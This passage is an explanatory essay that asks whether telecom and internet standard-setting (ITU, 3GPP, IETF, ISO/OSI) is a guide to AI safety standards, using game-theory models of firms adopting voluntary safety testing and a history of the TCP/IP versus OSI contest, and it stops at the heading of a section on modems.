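# How far telecom and internet standard-setting is a guide to AI safety standards

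## What standards do, and why AI policy looks to telecoms

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties apply repeatedly. It might set the dimensions of a shipping container, the signals that two modems exchange, or the checks a manufacturer runs before a ventilator leaves the factory. Engineers negotiate most formal standards in committees, under organisations that governments recognise. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* gives the usual official definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use.

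In everyday use, "standard" has a broader meaning than the official definition. *Standards in the International Telecommunications Regime* (Werle, 2001) notes that the official definition excludes everything unofficial groups write, as well as de facto standards, which spread because a dominant firm pushes them or because enough people happen to adopt them. Much of computing depends on these excluded standards. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) counts PyTorch and TensorFlow, software libraries that AI researchers build on, as standards in this looser sense.

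Standards differ in their purpose and in what they govern, and people often confuse the two. An interoperability standard is meant to make products or networks from different makers work together. A safety standard is meant to prevent harm by limiting a product's behaviour or properties. A standard may govern a product or the way an organisation works, and in the second case it is called a process standard. Legal definitions do little to separate these categories. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lists interoperability alongside environmental protection, health and safety among the characteristics that a technical specification may fix.

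The Wi-Fi protocol, which the engineers' association IEEE publishes as 802.11, specifies how a laptop and a router set up a radio connection. It governs a product, and its purpose is to let any laptop work with any router. A limit on the current that may leak from the casing of a heart monitor also governs a product, but its purpose is to protect the patient from a shock, since nobody needs one heart monitor to match another.

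ISO 9001, a quality management standard, sets requirements for how an organisation works, not for any particular product. A firm that follows it writes down how it works, checks the results and corrects what goes wrong, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. Cihon groups it with Wi-Fi because it gives buyers and suppliers in different countries a shared understanding of how the supplier runs its business, which helps them contract with each other. An AI risk management system also governs an organisation, but its aim is to prevent harm. The developer lists the harms its systems might cause, rates them, decides what to do about each and puts named people in charge.

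A process standard affects the product only indirectly, and for AI the link is weak. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ISO 27001, an information security standard. It governs how a company manages security, whereas rules for AI have to deal with how a deployed model behaves, and a model may respond to new prompts in ways that nobody foresaw when certifying it. Two developers could follow the same risk procedure exactly and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

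### How a voluntary standard gets its force

Most standards are voluntary in the trade-law sense. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade uses "standard" only for a document with which compliance is voluntary, and calls a mandatory one a "technical regulation". A standard may become a technical regulation if a law mandates it, as the Australian foreign ministry explains in *Technical barriers to trade*.

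It can be hard to tell a voluntary standard from a mandatory rule. The United States let anyone sell tuna without a "dolphin-safe" label but set the conditions for using the label, and Mexico argued at the WTO that this amounted to a mandatory rule. Mexico won on that point, though one panellist dissented and classed the scheme as a voluntary standard, according to *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement*.

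The plainest way to give a voluntary standard force is to write it into law. The EU has a gentler method. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard in support of legislation, and if the result satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows this harmonised standard then has a presumption of conformity. The reference page *Harmonised standard* explains that under the EU's 2024 regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products, for example, such a manufacturer need not separately demonstrate that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their products meet the requirements.

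Governments are also large customers. Cihon reports that when a manager at the US Department of Defense wants a supplier to follow a software engineering standard, the manager cites it in the request for proposals, puts it in the contract and later judges the supplier's compliance. A more recent example, from Wasi and colleagues, is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the components in a program. An executive order and the procurement mandates that followed made it a de facto requirement in the United States. Multinational companies make similar demands of their contractors. Cihon adds that following a standard can protect a firm in a lawsuit and lower its insurance premiums.

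International trade law also encourages countries to adopt international standards, but only weakly. WTO members that regulate a product are supposed to use the international standard where a suitable one exists, but they may depart from it when urgent problems of safety or national security arise. Few cases reach a formal dispute. For 2015, Cihon reports about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes.

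Market pressure can also lead firms to adopt a standard. Werle describes how a single compatibility standard can come to prevail, after which producers and users feel compelled to conform even if they would have preferred a different one. This pressure comes from other people's choices and doesn't depend on anyone requiring the standard, but it works only where a standard's value lies in matching what others do. Statutes, purchasing rules and supply contracts can add force to any standard, whether for Wi-Fi or leakage current, as long as somebody outside the firm insists on it.

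### The organisations that write them

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the oldest of the relevant bodies. States founded it in 1865 so that telegrams could cross borders. It is now a United Nations agency with 194 member states and more than a thousand other members from industry, academia and government. It calls its telecoms standards "recommendations".

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. According to ATIS, the American partner, it is a December 1998 collaboration agreement among seven telecoms standards bodies from Japan, China, Europe, the United States, India and South Korea. It began with 3G, and its working groups later specified 4G and 5G.

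The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the internet's core protocols, such as the rules for addressing and delivering packets of data. People take part as individuals rather than as representatives of a country. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and the groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of counting votes.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set standards for a far wider range of products, from shipping containers to medical equipment. Their members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Since 1987 the two have run a joint committee on information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42, which first met in 2018, writes AI standards.

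CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They and the telecoms institute ETSI are the bodies the European Commission can ask for a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and it works on standards to support the EU's AI Act.

Official status does not always match practical influence among these bodies. The EU regulation names ISO, the IEC and the ITU as the international standardisation bodies, but not 3GPP or the IETF. ETSI and the other partners can give 3GPP's specifications official status in their own countries or regions, while the IETF's protocols have mostly spread without it.

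### Why telecoms became the comparison

AI policy looks to telecoms partly because the same organisations now set standards for both. The ITU had published 120 AI standards and was developing 130 more when its deputy secretary-general, Lamanauskas, wrote *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*. ISO and the IEC placed their AI subcommittee under the committee that already handled file formats and data security. Telecoms companies also send staff to these organisations' meetings. Nokia's *Standards are key in the fragmented landscape of AI regulations*, co-written by the company's head of standards, argues that AI should follow telecoms, which worked on compatibility internationally from 1865 onwards, rather than the electrical industry, which developed country by country and left the world with incompatible plugs and voltages.

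The comparison has a basis beyond professional habit. Telecoms standards achieved global reach, so people can use their mobile phone numbers almost anywhere. AI developers also sell across borders, in jurisdictions with different rules.

Telecoms standards also took shape among rival states. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* describes how the ITU, under the Chinese secretary-general Houlin Zhao, went from relative obscurity to a key site of competition between China and the United States. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024) calls AI standardisation a "major battleground" among the United States, the EU and China. Cihon warned in 2019 that AI standards might become more contentious over time, as telecoms standards had. Lamanauskas draws a more hopeful lesson. In a podcast conversation written up by the journalist Mukherjee,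 Lamanauskas pointed out that telecoms once had competing mobile standards, GSM and CDMA, but that they eventually converged.

Telecoms and AI both involve large sums of money, and technical committees play a large role in both. Werle observes that specifications that look like engineering details affect the competitive position of firms and the economic welfare of nations. Delegates must argue in technical terms, but as Cihon notes, sound technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, each with different winners. The telecom experience suggests that AI committees may be political too.

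By 2025 researchers were using the comparison as a method. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from four case studies. Two cover telecommunications and the architecture of the internet, and the other two cover nanomaterials and European environmental data.

These resemblances are mostly about how parties reach agreement: who takes part, what they stand to gain and how they argue. They don't show whether anyone will follow the standard afterwards. The Nokia article concedes that AI governance standards differ from the technical standards of 3GPP and the IETF, because the AI standards offer guidance on matters such as terminology and management.

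### Two meanings of "interoperability"

The vocabulary of AI policy makes the field sound closer to telecoms than it is. In May 2024 the EU and ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration, which endorsed "interoperable" governance frameworks for AI, and the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted the same year, uses the word repeatedly. To a telecoms engineer the word means that machines can exchange data, but the diplomats mostly meant that legal regimes should be compatible.

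Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical interoperability, which is a connection between systems, services or platforms, from regulatory interoperability, which is deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries build the same standard into their regulations. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to whatever enables different jurisdictions to work towards a common understanding and implementation of AI safety governance. It presents legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented rules and fully harmonised ones.

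The plug analogy mixes the two senses. A plug that doesn't fit the socket delivers no power, but a model that is legal in one country and banned in another runs equally well in both, and the obstacle is legal. Firms gain when legal regimes recognise each other's rules, because they can avoid paying for the same assessment twice. This gives them a reason to want the same rules everywhere, but not to want those rules to be strict.

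Some proposals combine the two kinds of standard. Wasi and colleagues call for "ISO-like interoperability protocols", meaning a machine-readable label that would travel with an AI system and report its bias, energy use and data sources in a fixed format. The format would be an interoperability standard in the engineer's sense, since regulators' and buyers' software could read any developer's label. But a label could follow the format correctly even if the model it described were badly biased. Wasi and colleagues state that the shared metrics would not harmonise the legal thresholds.

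"Interoperability" here has only its engineering meaning, that products or networks from different makers work together. The term for legal regimes accepting each other's rules is "mutual recognition".

### The objection in plain words

A phone that cannot call other phones is worthless. An AI model whose developer ignored a safety standard still works, and it still sells.

If a handset maker departed from the mobile standard to save money, its phones would fail to connect, customers would return them, and the maker would go back to the standard without any inspection. Werle calls such standards "self-enforcing". Cihon concludes that they may need an organisation to establish them, but not one to maintain them, because the parties' interests already align.

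Suppose an AI developer skips an expensive round of testing for dangerous capabilities. The model answers questions and writes code as well as before, and it may reach the market sooner. Most customers will never notice, and if the model later helps someone carry out an attack, many of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the developer. Cihon compares the developer to a polluter, because others suffer most of the harm. Someone therefore has to check for compliance and penalise developers that fall short. Asked about enforcement, Lamanauskas said it falls mostly to national governments. That arrangement was workable for the ITU's telephone signalling standards, because equipment that didn't follow them couldn't work properly with other equipment. An AI safety standard depends much more on enforcement.

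Safety can still be profitable. A hospital may refuse to buy an uncertified system, and an insurer may charge more to cover one. Some internet standards, meanwhile, are not self-enforcing. A network that lets its customers send packets with a false sender address serves those customers just as well as one that blocks such packets, and the attacks they make possible hit other networks.

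## What game theory says about the two kinds of standard

Failing to follow a standard can hurt the company responsible, as when its handsets cannot connect, or strangers, as when packets carry false sender addresses. Economists usually analyse this difference with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of the players, the options open to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of choices. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If universal adoption of a standard is an equilibrium, adopters keep to it out of self-interest. Otherwise, somebody has to change the payoffs to stop adopters from abandoning it.

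### Two firms and two technologies

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses a two-player game to explain how firms settle on an interoperability standard. Suppose firms X and Y have each developed a technology, and each must decide which of the two to build into its products. Each firm earns C if they choose the same one, and a smaller amount, B, if they choose different ones, because their products then do not work together. The firm whose technology becomes the common standard earns an additional D. Let C be 6, B be 3 and D be 2. In each cell below, firm X's payoff comes first.

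| | Firm Y uses X's technology | Firm Y uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm X uses its own** | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **Firm X uses Y's technology** | 3, 3 | 6, 8 |

Suppose both firms adopt X's technology. Firm X earns 8. Firm Y earns 6, instead of the 8 it hoped for. Either firm would earn only 3 if it switched technologies alone, so both stay. They would also have stayed with Y's technology if that had won. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

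The firms may fail to agree on a standard because each gains 2 (D) by getting its way, so it may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. A firm that holds out earns 8 if the other gives in and 3 if it doesn't. A firm that gives in earns 6 if the other holds out, and 3 if both give in at once and swap technologies. With these numbers, a firm should hold out if it thinks the chance that the other will give in is above 3/8. If both hold out, each earns 3, less than the 6 that even the loser would earn if they agreed. A larger D makes deadlock more likely. With D at 10, a firm would hold out even if it thought the other had only a one-in-five chance of giving in.

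Farrell and Simcoe list several sources of vested interest in a standard. A firm with many customers favours a standard that works with what those customers already own. A firm that is ahead in building products for a draft standard wants the committee to finish quickly, while its rivals want delay. Patent holders hope to collect royalties. Firms also like to standardise the parts that complement their own speciality but keep the speciality out of the standard.

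Such fights can last for years, but they are about which standard to adopt. Once the firms have agreed, the standard is self-enforcing. Farrell and Simcoe observe that standards bodies typically have no power to enforce what they publish, and rely on persuasion and network effects instead. They also summarise a 1988 model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which a committee gets firms to a common standard more often than an open contest in the market does, but takes longer.

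All this assumes that both firms want compatibility. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) treat that as a choice. Each firm can fight to establish a standard or compete within a shared one, and firms in the same industry may prefer different forms of competition. Suppose firm X is so large that it earns 9 when the products do not work together, more than the 8 it would earn by winning. It would then rather keep changing its interface than let Y connect. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) think that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and that incompatibility is especially profitable for dominant firms. An interoperability standard is self-enforcing only among firms that gain from compatibility, and the biggest firm in a market may not be one of them.

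### Tipping, lock-in and excess inertia

In most markets, many adopters choose one after another, so expectations matter a great deal. Farrell and Klemperer say a good has a direct network effect if, as more people adopt it, each user's payoff from adopting it rises and so does each user's incentive to adopt it. People therefore adopt the network they expect to win, which makes it win. Economists call this tipping. Early on, a few customers or a lucky accident can swing the competition between incompatible networks, but later the market locks in. The preferences of early adopters therefore count for more than those of later ones, which Farrell and Klemperer call "excess early power".

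Lock-in can keep firms on a worse technology. Suppose that, years later, a better technology appears that would earn each firm 8 if both used it, compared with the 6 each earns now. A firm that switches alone earns only 3, so switching is worthwhile only if it thinks the other firm's chance of switching is above 3/8, as in the earlier contest. If each doubts that the other will switch, both may stay where they are, although both would gain from switching together.

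In the 1980s, Farrell and Saloner called this problem excess inertia. In their account, firms don't know how keen the others are on the new technology. A moderately keen firm will switch after another firm does but won't go first, so if every firm is moderately keen, none of them switches. If the firms knew each other's preferences and moved in turn, the first could switch, confident that the rest would follow. Farrell and Klemperer agree that moving in turn prevents the starkest cases of firms getting stuck, provided one trusts long chains of reasoning about what later movers will do. Users can also abandon an old standard too readily, the opposite failure, called "excess momentum".

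The internet's addressing protocol seems a fair example of inertia. The IETF published a draft standard for a new version, IPv6, in 1998, and there was wide agreement that the internet needed the extra addresses. But *Sectors and Strategies of Global Communications Regulation* (Holznagel and Werle, 2004) describes how vendors hesitated to build IPv6 equipment while users had no IPv6 addresses, and users did not ask for addresses while there was no good equipment. Holznagel and Werle otherwise saw little need for governments in this kind of standard-setting, but they thought public support could help here.

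### Five firms and a safety standard

Now suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to adopt a standard for safety testing. Adopting it costs a firm 4 and benefits each of the five firms, including the adopter, by 1, perhaps because it makes a scandal that would damage the whole industry less likely.

A firm that adopts alone pays 4 and gets 1 back, so it loses 3, while the other four gain 1 each without paying. If all five adopt, each pays 4 and receives 5, for a net gain of 1. But a firm that drops out of full adoption still receives 4 from the others and pays nothing, so it gains 4 instead of 1. However many others adopt, a firm is 3 better off not adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody adopts and everyone gets 0, although each firm would gain 1 if all five adopted.

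Somebody has to close the gap of 3 to make adoption worthwhile. A fine of more than 3 on firms that do not adopt would close it, as would a premium of more than 3 that customers pay to each adopter. If inspectors catch only half of the non-adopters, the fine has to exceed 6, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 30.

If a fine deters everyone, nobody pays it, though the inspectors still cost money. Buyers would have to pay a premium to every firm that adopts the standard, which for five firms would come to more than 15 in total. They would also need to know which firms had done the work, because a firm that obtained the label without doing it would collect the premium and save the 4 that the work costs.

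The fine or the premium also can't safely be withdrawn later. A firm gains 3 by not adopting, whether none or all four of the others have adopted, so a firm that adopted because of the fine will stop when the fine goes. Promises don't solve the problem either. All five firms might sincerely agree to adopt, since each gets 1 if they all do and 0 if none do, but each would then gain 3 by quietly breaking the agreement.

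The example is more favorable to industry self-regulation than many real cases, because the firms themselves would be better off if they all adopted. Suppose each adoption gave each firm only 0.5, and the rest of the benefit went to the public. Full adoption would then bring each firm 2.5 at a cost of 4. It would be in the firms' own interest to have no standard, and trust among them would not help. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same distinction. It argues that when companies do too little about harms to others, this is a collective action problem for the companies only if the outcome is bad for them too.

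The game also assumes that each adoption adds the same amount of safety, which is false when one careless participant can undo everyone else's precautions.

### When a safety standard rewards agreement

Suppose next that adopters benefit from each other's adoption. They might share the cost of audits, or foreign regulators might recognise a certificate more readily when more firms hold it. Let this benefit be worth 1 to each adopter for every other adopter, and nothing to firms that stay out.

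| Other firms that have adopted | Gain from adopting, original game | Gain from adopting, with shared benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | +1 |

A firm that adopts alone still loses 3. But a firm that joins four adopters now ends up with 5, compared with 4 if it stays out. So two outcomes are stable: no firm adopts, or every firm does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

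Remedies work differently in this game. The government still needs a fine of more than 3 to get the first firm to adopt, but once all five have adopted, it can repeal the fine and they will keep to the standard. A pledge to adopt if everyone else does can now help, because a firm that expects the others to honour it does best by honouring it too. The problem is now getting adoption started, much as with IPv6.

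A safety standard doesn't necessarily have network effects just because every firm gains when the others adopt it. Farrell and Klemperer's definition requires both a firm's payoff and its incentive to adopt to rise as others adopt. In the original game the payoff rises with each adopter, but the incentive stays at −3. If outsiders also received the shared benefits, the incentive would go back to −3 however many firms adopted, so network effects require a benefit that adopters can withhold from everyone else.

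The shared benefit also has to be large enough. At 0.5 per adopter, the fifth firm would gain 2 from it, which does not cover the gap of 3, so full adoption would break down. Real savings are unlikely to grow by the same amount with each new adopter. If a shared audit scheme has a fixed cost, the second member cuts each firm's share from the whole cost to half, while the fifth cuts it only from a quarter to a fifth.

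Even in the numerical example, full adoption is fragile. If one firm leaves the safety scheme, it loses 1, whereas in the interoperability game the winner of the contest would lose 5 by leaving and the other firm would lose 3. If two of the five firms left the safety scheme, each of the remaining three would gain 1 by also leaving.

Manufacturers can avoid repeat testing when regulators recognise the same test. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, report that American and European regulators required different crash-test dummies, even though both sides had helped to agree a "World Side Impact Dummy" in 2004. Makers of cars and airbags therefore had to run at least two sets of tests. A test that both regulators accepted would be worth more to a manufacturer than one that only one accepted, and each further country that accepted it would add to its value.

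But recognition can also undermine a strict standard. Suppose a lax version costs 1 and makes nothing safer, but auditors and regulators treat the two versions as equivalent. If four firms adopt the strict version, the fifth gets 5 by joining them and 7 by adopting the lax one. If every firm reasons that way, all five adopt the lax version and get 3 each. The firms are then in a prisoner's dilemma again, and the solution is to refuse recognition to the lax version. Interoperability standards carry the same risk. Farrell and Simcoe cite a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a technology's sponsor picks the friendliest standards body whose endorsement will still persuade users.

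### How scholars classify standards

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, contrast network externalities, which create a coordination game, with what they call Pigovian externalities, which create a prisoner's dilemma. The latter are named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who studied costs that fall on bystanders and do not show up in prices.

Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological externalities from those that arise when governments make policy. Smoke that drifts over a border is a physical externality. If one country relaxed its testing rules to attract developers and its neighbours felt they had to follow, that would be a policy externality, and it could put governments in the same dilemma as the five firms. Combining this distinction with the first gives four situations. Abbott and Snidal argue that each typically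 calls for its own mix of private and public governance, at a national, regional or global level depending on the problem's scope.

Werle calls the two kinds of standard "coordinative" and "regulative". Coordinative standards aim at compatibility. They emerge from markets or from negotiation among interested parties, work like conventions, and extend across a whole industry regardless of borders. Regulative standards aim to prevent harm to others by making those who cause it bear the cost. A government imposes them, and they apply only within its territory. Werle expects that if firms or states try to agree on a regulative standard without enforcement, they will get none, or one well below the optimum.

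Werle's scheme ties a standard's aim to its origin, so it has no obvious place for voluntary safety standards, which include most AI safety standards. Committees with no legal authority write a great many safety standards. Farrell and Simcoe classed about 43 per cent of the American National Standards in a 2006 catalogue as compatibility standards and found that much of the rest concerned safety and performance measurement.

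In a later article, Holznagel and Werle take a more flexible view and write that many measures blend the two kinds. Their example is the system of internet domain names. It began as a pure coordination problem, since people needed names that were easier to remember than numbers. Then names ending in ".com" became valuable, which changed the payoffs although the technology stayed much the same. A company could find that somebody else had already registered its trademark as a domain name for next to nothing. Allocating names now created losers, so ICANN, the private corporation that took over the job in 1998, needed procedures for settling disputes as well as a technical scheme.

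Cihon fits voluntary safety standards in by asking two separate questions. One is whether the standard rests on network effects or needs enforcement, which may come from regulators, customers or public pressure. The other is whether it governs a product or a process. These are some of Cihon's examples:

| | Network | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Wi-Fi protocol; shipping container dimensions | Forest Stewardship Council label; CE marking for goods sold in Europe |
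| **Process** | ISO 9001 (quality); ISO 27001 (information security) | ISO 14001 (environmental management); ISO 26262 (safety of electronics in cars) |

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are both process standards that auditors certify, but they sit in different cells because the work they require benefits different people. A supplier that manages quality well under ISO 9001 gives its customers better parts, which they have a reason to pay for. Good waste management under ISO 14001 benefits the people downstream of a factory, most of whom are not its customers. Firms therefore need another reason to adopt ISO 14001, and Cihon points to the good reputation that certification brings, particularly with environmental regulators.

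Certification also serves a different purpose for each kind of standard. In Cihon's account, a firm certifies its compliance with a network standard to signal that it qualifies for the network's benefits. With an enforced standard, auditors have to guard against firms' temptation to defect.

In practice the cells overlap. A supplier that cuts corners between ISO 9001 audits saves money at its customers' expense, so the auditor is policing there too. The certificate also helps a supplier stand out only while some competitors lack it, which is the reverse of a network effect. ISO 27001 looks even more mixed, because a company with poor security can lose other people's data. ISO 14001, like ISO 9001, offers firms a single certificate recognised in many countries. Cihon's placements are best read as judgements about which benefit is larger. Finding out whether the certificates change what firms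 do requires statistical evidence.

Enforced standards can still spread widely. According to Cihon, firms in 171 countries held more than 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates by 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. This is far more adoption than a simple prisoner's dilemma would predict, so something must have given firms a reason to adopt the standard. Cihon is less hopeful about safety in basic AI research. Activities are harder to reward the further they are from a market transaction, and a laboratory's conduct during research is far from any sale. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

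### Where the payoffs may be wrong

The five-firm game assumes that a firm gains 1 from its own safety and that safety costs it 4. If it gained 5, it would adopt the standard regardless of what the others did. Askell and colleagues think this could happen, because customers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and victims sue. Managers and employees also care about the people their products affect. In established industries such as pharmaceuticals, where getting to market early is also valuable, companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that liability, regulation and market pressure already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

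These incentives work less well for AI. A buyer cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. A court also cannot collect more than a company has, so a firm worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage has reason to weigh only the first $10 billion. A firm's own interest is therefore probably a much better safeguard against everyday failures than against catastrophic ones.

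Consumers might also create a network effect. In a footnote to *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards*, Barrett and Yang (1999) suggest that food safety standards can have network externalities, because people take a product's general acceptance as a sign that it is safe. If so, a market could tip toward a safety standard as it does toward a video format. If most AI developers met a testing standard, buyers might start to wonder whether products from the others were safe.

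Barrett and Yang assume this in their model and do not test it. The effect would also favour any widespread standard, whether or not it is safe. In their model, network effects also keep new standards out. Domestic firms with an established product, and a government that cares about the people who own that product, generally have no incentive to adopt an international standard that differs from what they already use. The paper cites a 1989 congressional research report that found only 17 of roughly 89,000 standards recognised in the United States had international origins. If each large AI developer has built its own testing regime by the time a common one arrives, inertia could make them less likely to adopt it.

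A standard can also prevent harm by making things fit together. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore early in the twentieth century, many of the crews that came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York had to stand idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli use the story to show that standardisation can matter for public safety. The payoffs are those of an interoperability standard, since a town gains from using the same couplings as its neighbours. An incident-reporting format for AI might work in the same way. Whether a standard needs enforcement depends on its payoffs, and its purpose is only a rough guide to those.

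People may also misjudge the payoffs or disagree about them. Firms sometimes fight over an interoperability standard and then discover they did not need a common one. Farrell and Simcoe mention Bluetooth, whose designers meant it for home networking. It lost that market to Wi-Fi and now connects headsets and keyboards.

For AI, the main dispute is over how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues assume the advantage is at least moderate, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. Companies that come later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face clearer regulation, and some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If so, a firm that stops to test loses less than it fears. Firms' mistaken beliefs about the payoffs can create a dilemma that the real payoffs would not, and accurate information alone would then resolve it.

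### What makes cooperation between AI developers more likely

Askell and colleagues say that a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment fall. It should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability that the other side will cooperate too. From this they derive five factors that favour cooperation: high trust that the other side will cooperate, a large gain if both sides do, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from defecting when the other side cooperates, and a bad result if neither side cooperates.

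In the five-firm games, a firm's trust in the others affects whether it should adopt only when benefits are shared. Suppose a firm expects the other four either all to adopt, with probability p, or all to stay out. In the original game, adopting is worth 4p − 3 and staying out is worth 4p, so adopting is worse by 3 at any level of trust. With shared benefits, adopting is worth 8p − 3, which beats staying out once p is above 3/4. Small changes to the payoffs in favor of adopting then lower the amount of trust a firm needs.

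| Factor | Change to the game with shared benefits | Firm adopts if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 3/4 |
| Shared upside | Full adoption pays 7 instead of 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Adopting alone loses 1 instead of 3 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Staying out while the others adopt pays 3 instead of 4 | 3/5 |
| Shared downside | If nobody adopts, each firm loses 1 instead of getting 0 | 2/3 |

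Laws and markets change the same payoffs. Fines and liability reduce what a firm gains by cutting corners when its rivals don't, and customers who pay for safety reduce what a firm loses by being the only careful one. Competition can strengthen the incentive to cut corners. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading companies are close together, because saving a little time may then decide who comes first.

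Even in the original game, repetition can make adoption worthwhile. Suppose the five firms face the same choice repeatedly, and each adopts as long as everyone has adopted so far but stops permanently once anyone stops. A firm that keeps adopting earns 1 in every round, while one that stops earns 4 once and nothing afterwards. Continuing is better if the chance of another round is always above 3/4, because the firm can then expect more than four rounds at 1 each.

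This depends on the firms noticing when one of them stops, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be clear whether a company is living up to an agreement. It also requires a next round that matters. Askell and colleagues argue that if one company could suddenly leap years ahead of the rest, responsible development would be more like a game played once, and the threat of later retaliation would count for little.

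Askell and colleagues propose correcting false beliefs about AI development, working jointly on research problems, opening development to more oversight, and giving companies stronger incentives to meet safety standards. Oversight looks the most useful of these for the original dilemma because it lets firms and regulators see who has defected, although somebody still has to act on that information. Askell and colleagues also compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation, one for nuclear power operators and one for chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

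## Histories of telecom and internet standards contests, and the lessons drawn for AI

In the two-firm game, a contest over a standard ends as soon as both firms choose. Real contests have lasted from a year to most of two decades, and governments have taken part as funders, customers and regulators. Three of the best-known contests were over the protocols that join computer networks, the modems that connected homes to the internet in the 1990s, and the radio systems used by early digital mobile phones.

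### TCP/IP against OSI

In the early 1970s several groups were building computer networks but had no agreed way to connect them. Most used packet switching, which splits a message into blocks, sends them separately and reassembles them at the other end. Louis Pouzin, a French engineer, designed a version in which each block, or datagram, travels independently. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated how a telephone network sets up a call. The historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), attributes this preference to their wish to protect revenue from their existing businesses.

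An international group of network researchers agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the CCITT, the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards. Telecoms engineers dominated the committee and rejected the proposal as too risky and untested. The group's first chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to work with Robert Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. There they directed a small community of ARPA-funded contractors in developing TCP/IP, the protocols that carry packets across today's internet.

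Many of the researchers Cerf left behind turned to ISO. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed a new ISO committee, whose project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). They wanted to make computers from different makers work together and to open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies. General Motors, which had dozens of plants filled with incompatible machines, was a leading supporter.

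ISO's rules let any interested party take part, so IBM and the telephone engineers joined the computer engineers. The computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits. The two groups agreed to include both as options, which made OSI larger and more complex. IBM's delegates exploited such disputes, and John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that IBM "played them like a violin".

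By the mid-1980s OSI had the support of the big computer companies and of governments in Europe, North America and Asia. Even the Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted advice to move to OSI. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. But the committees worked slowly. When Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk in 1989 called "Is OSI Too Late?", the audience stood and applauded. The project petered out in the mid-1990s.

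By then a growing number of people were using TCP/IP. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 the agency stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Anyone could implement the internet protocols for free, whereas equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO.

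Participants disagree about which of these factors mattered most. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, gives the winners' account: internet engineers kept testing prototype code while OSI's committees produced a hodgepodge, and American agencies never wavered in their funding. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a post to an internet history mailing list replying to Russell's article, thinks Russell dwells too much on the standards process and that TCP/IP's head start in users was a "Big Deal". *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to private firms, describing how start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco sold equipment to large organisations that urgently needed to connect their computers. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, quotes a summary of Russell's later book that says the internet's designers had an easier task because they had to satisfy only one customer,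 the Defense Department.

TCP/IP first got ahead because of ARPA's money and its 1983 ultimatum, which left users little choice. Once it was ahead, the gain from compatibility clearly helped it, since a new user could reach more people by joining the larger network. The American government's purchasing rule for OSI did not save that standard, because agencies still needed products that worked.

### The 56K modem war

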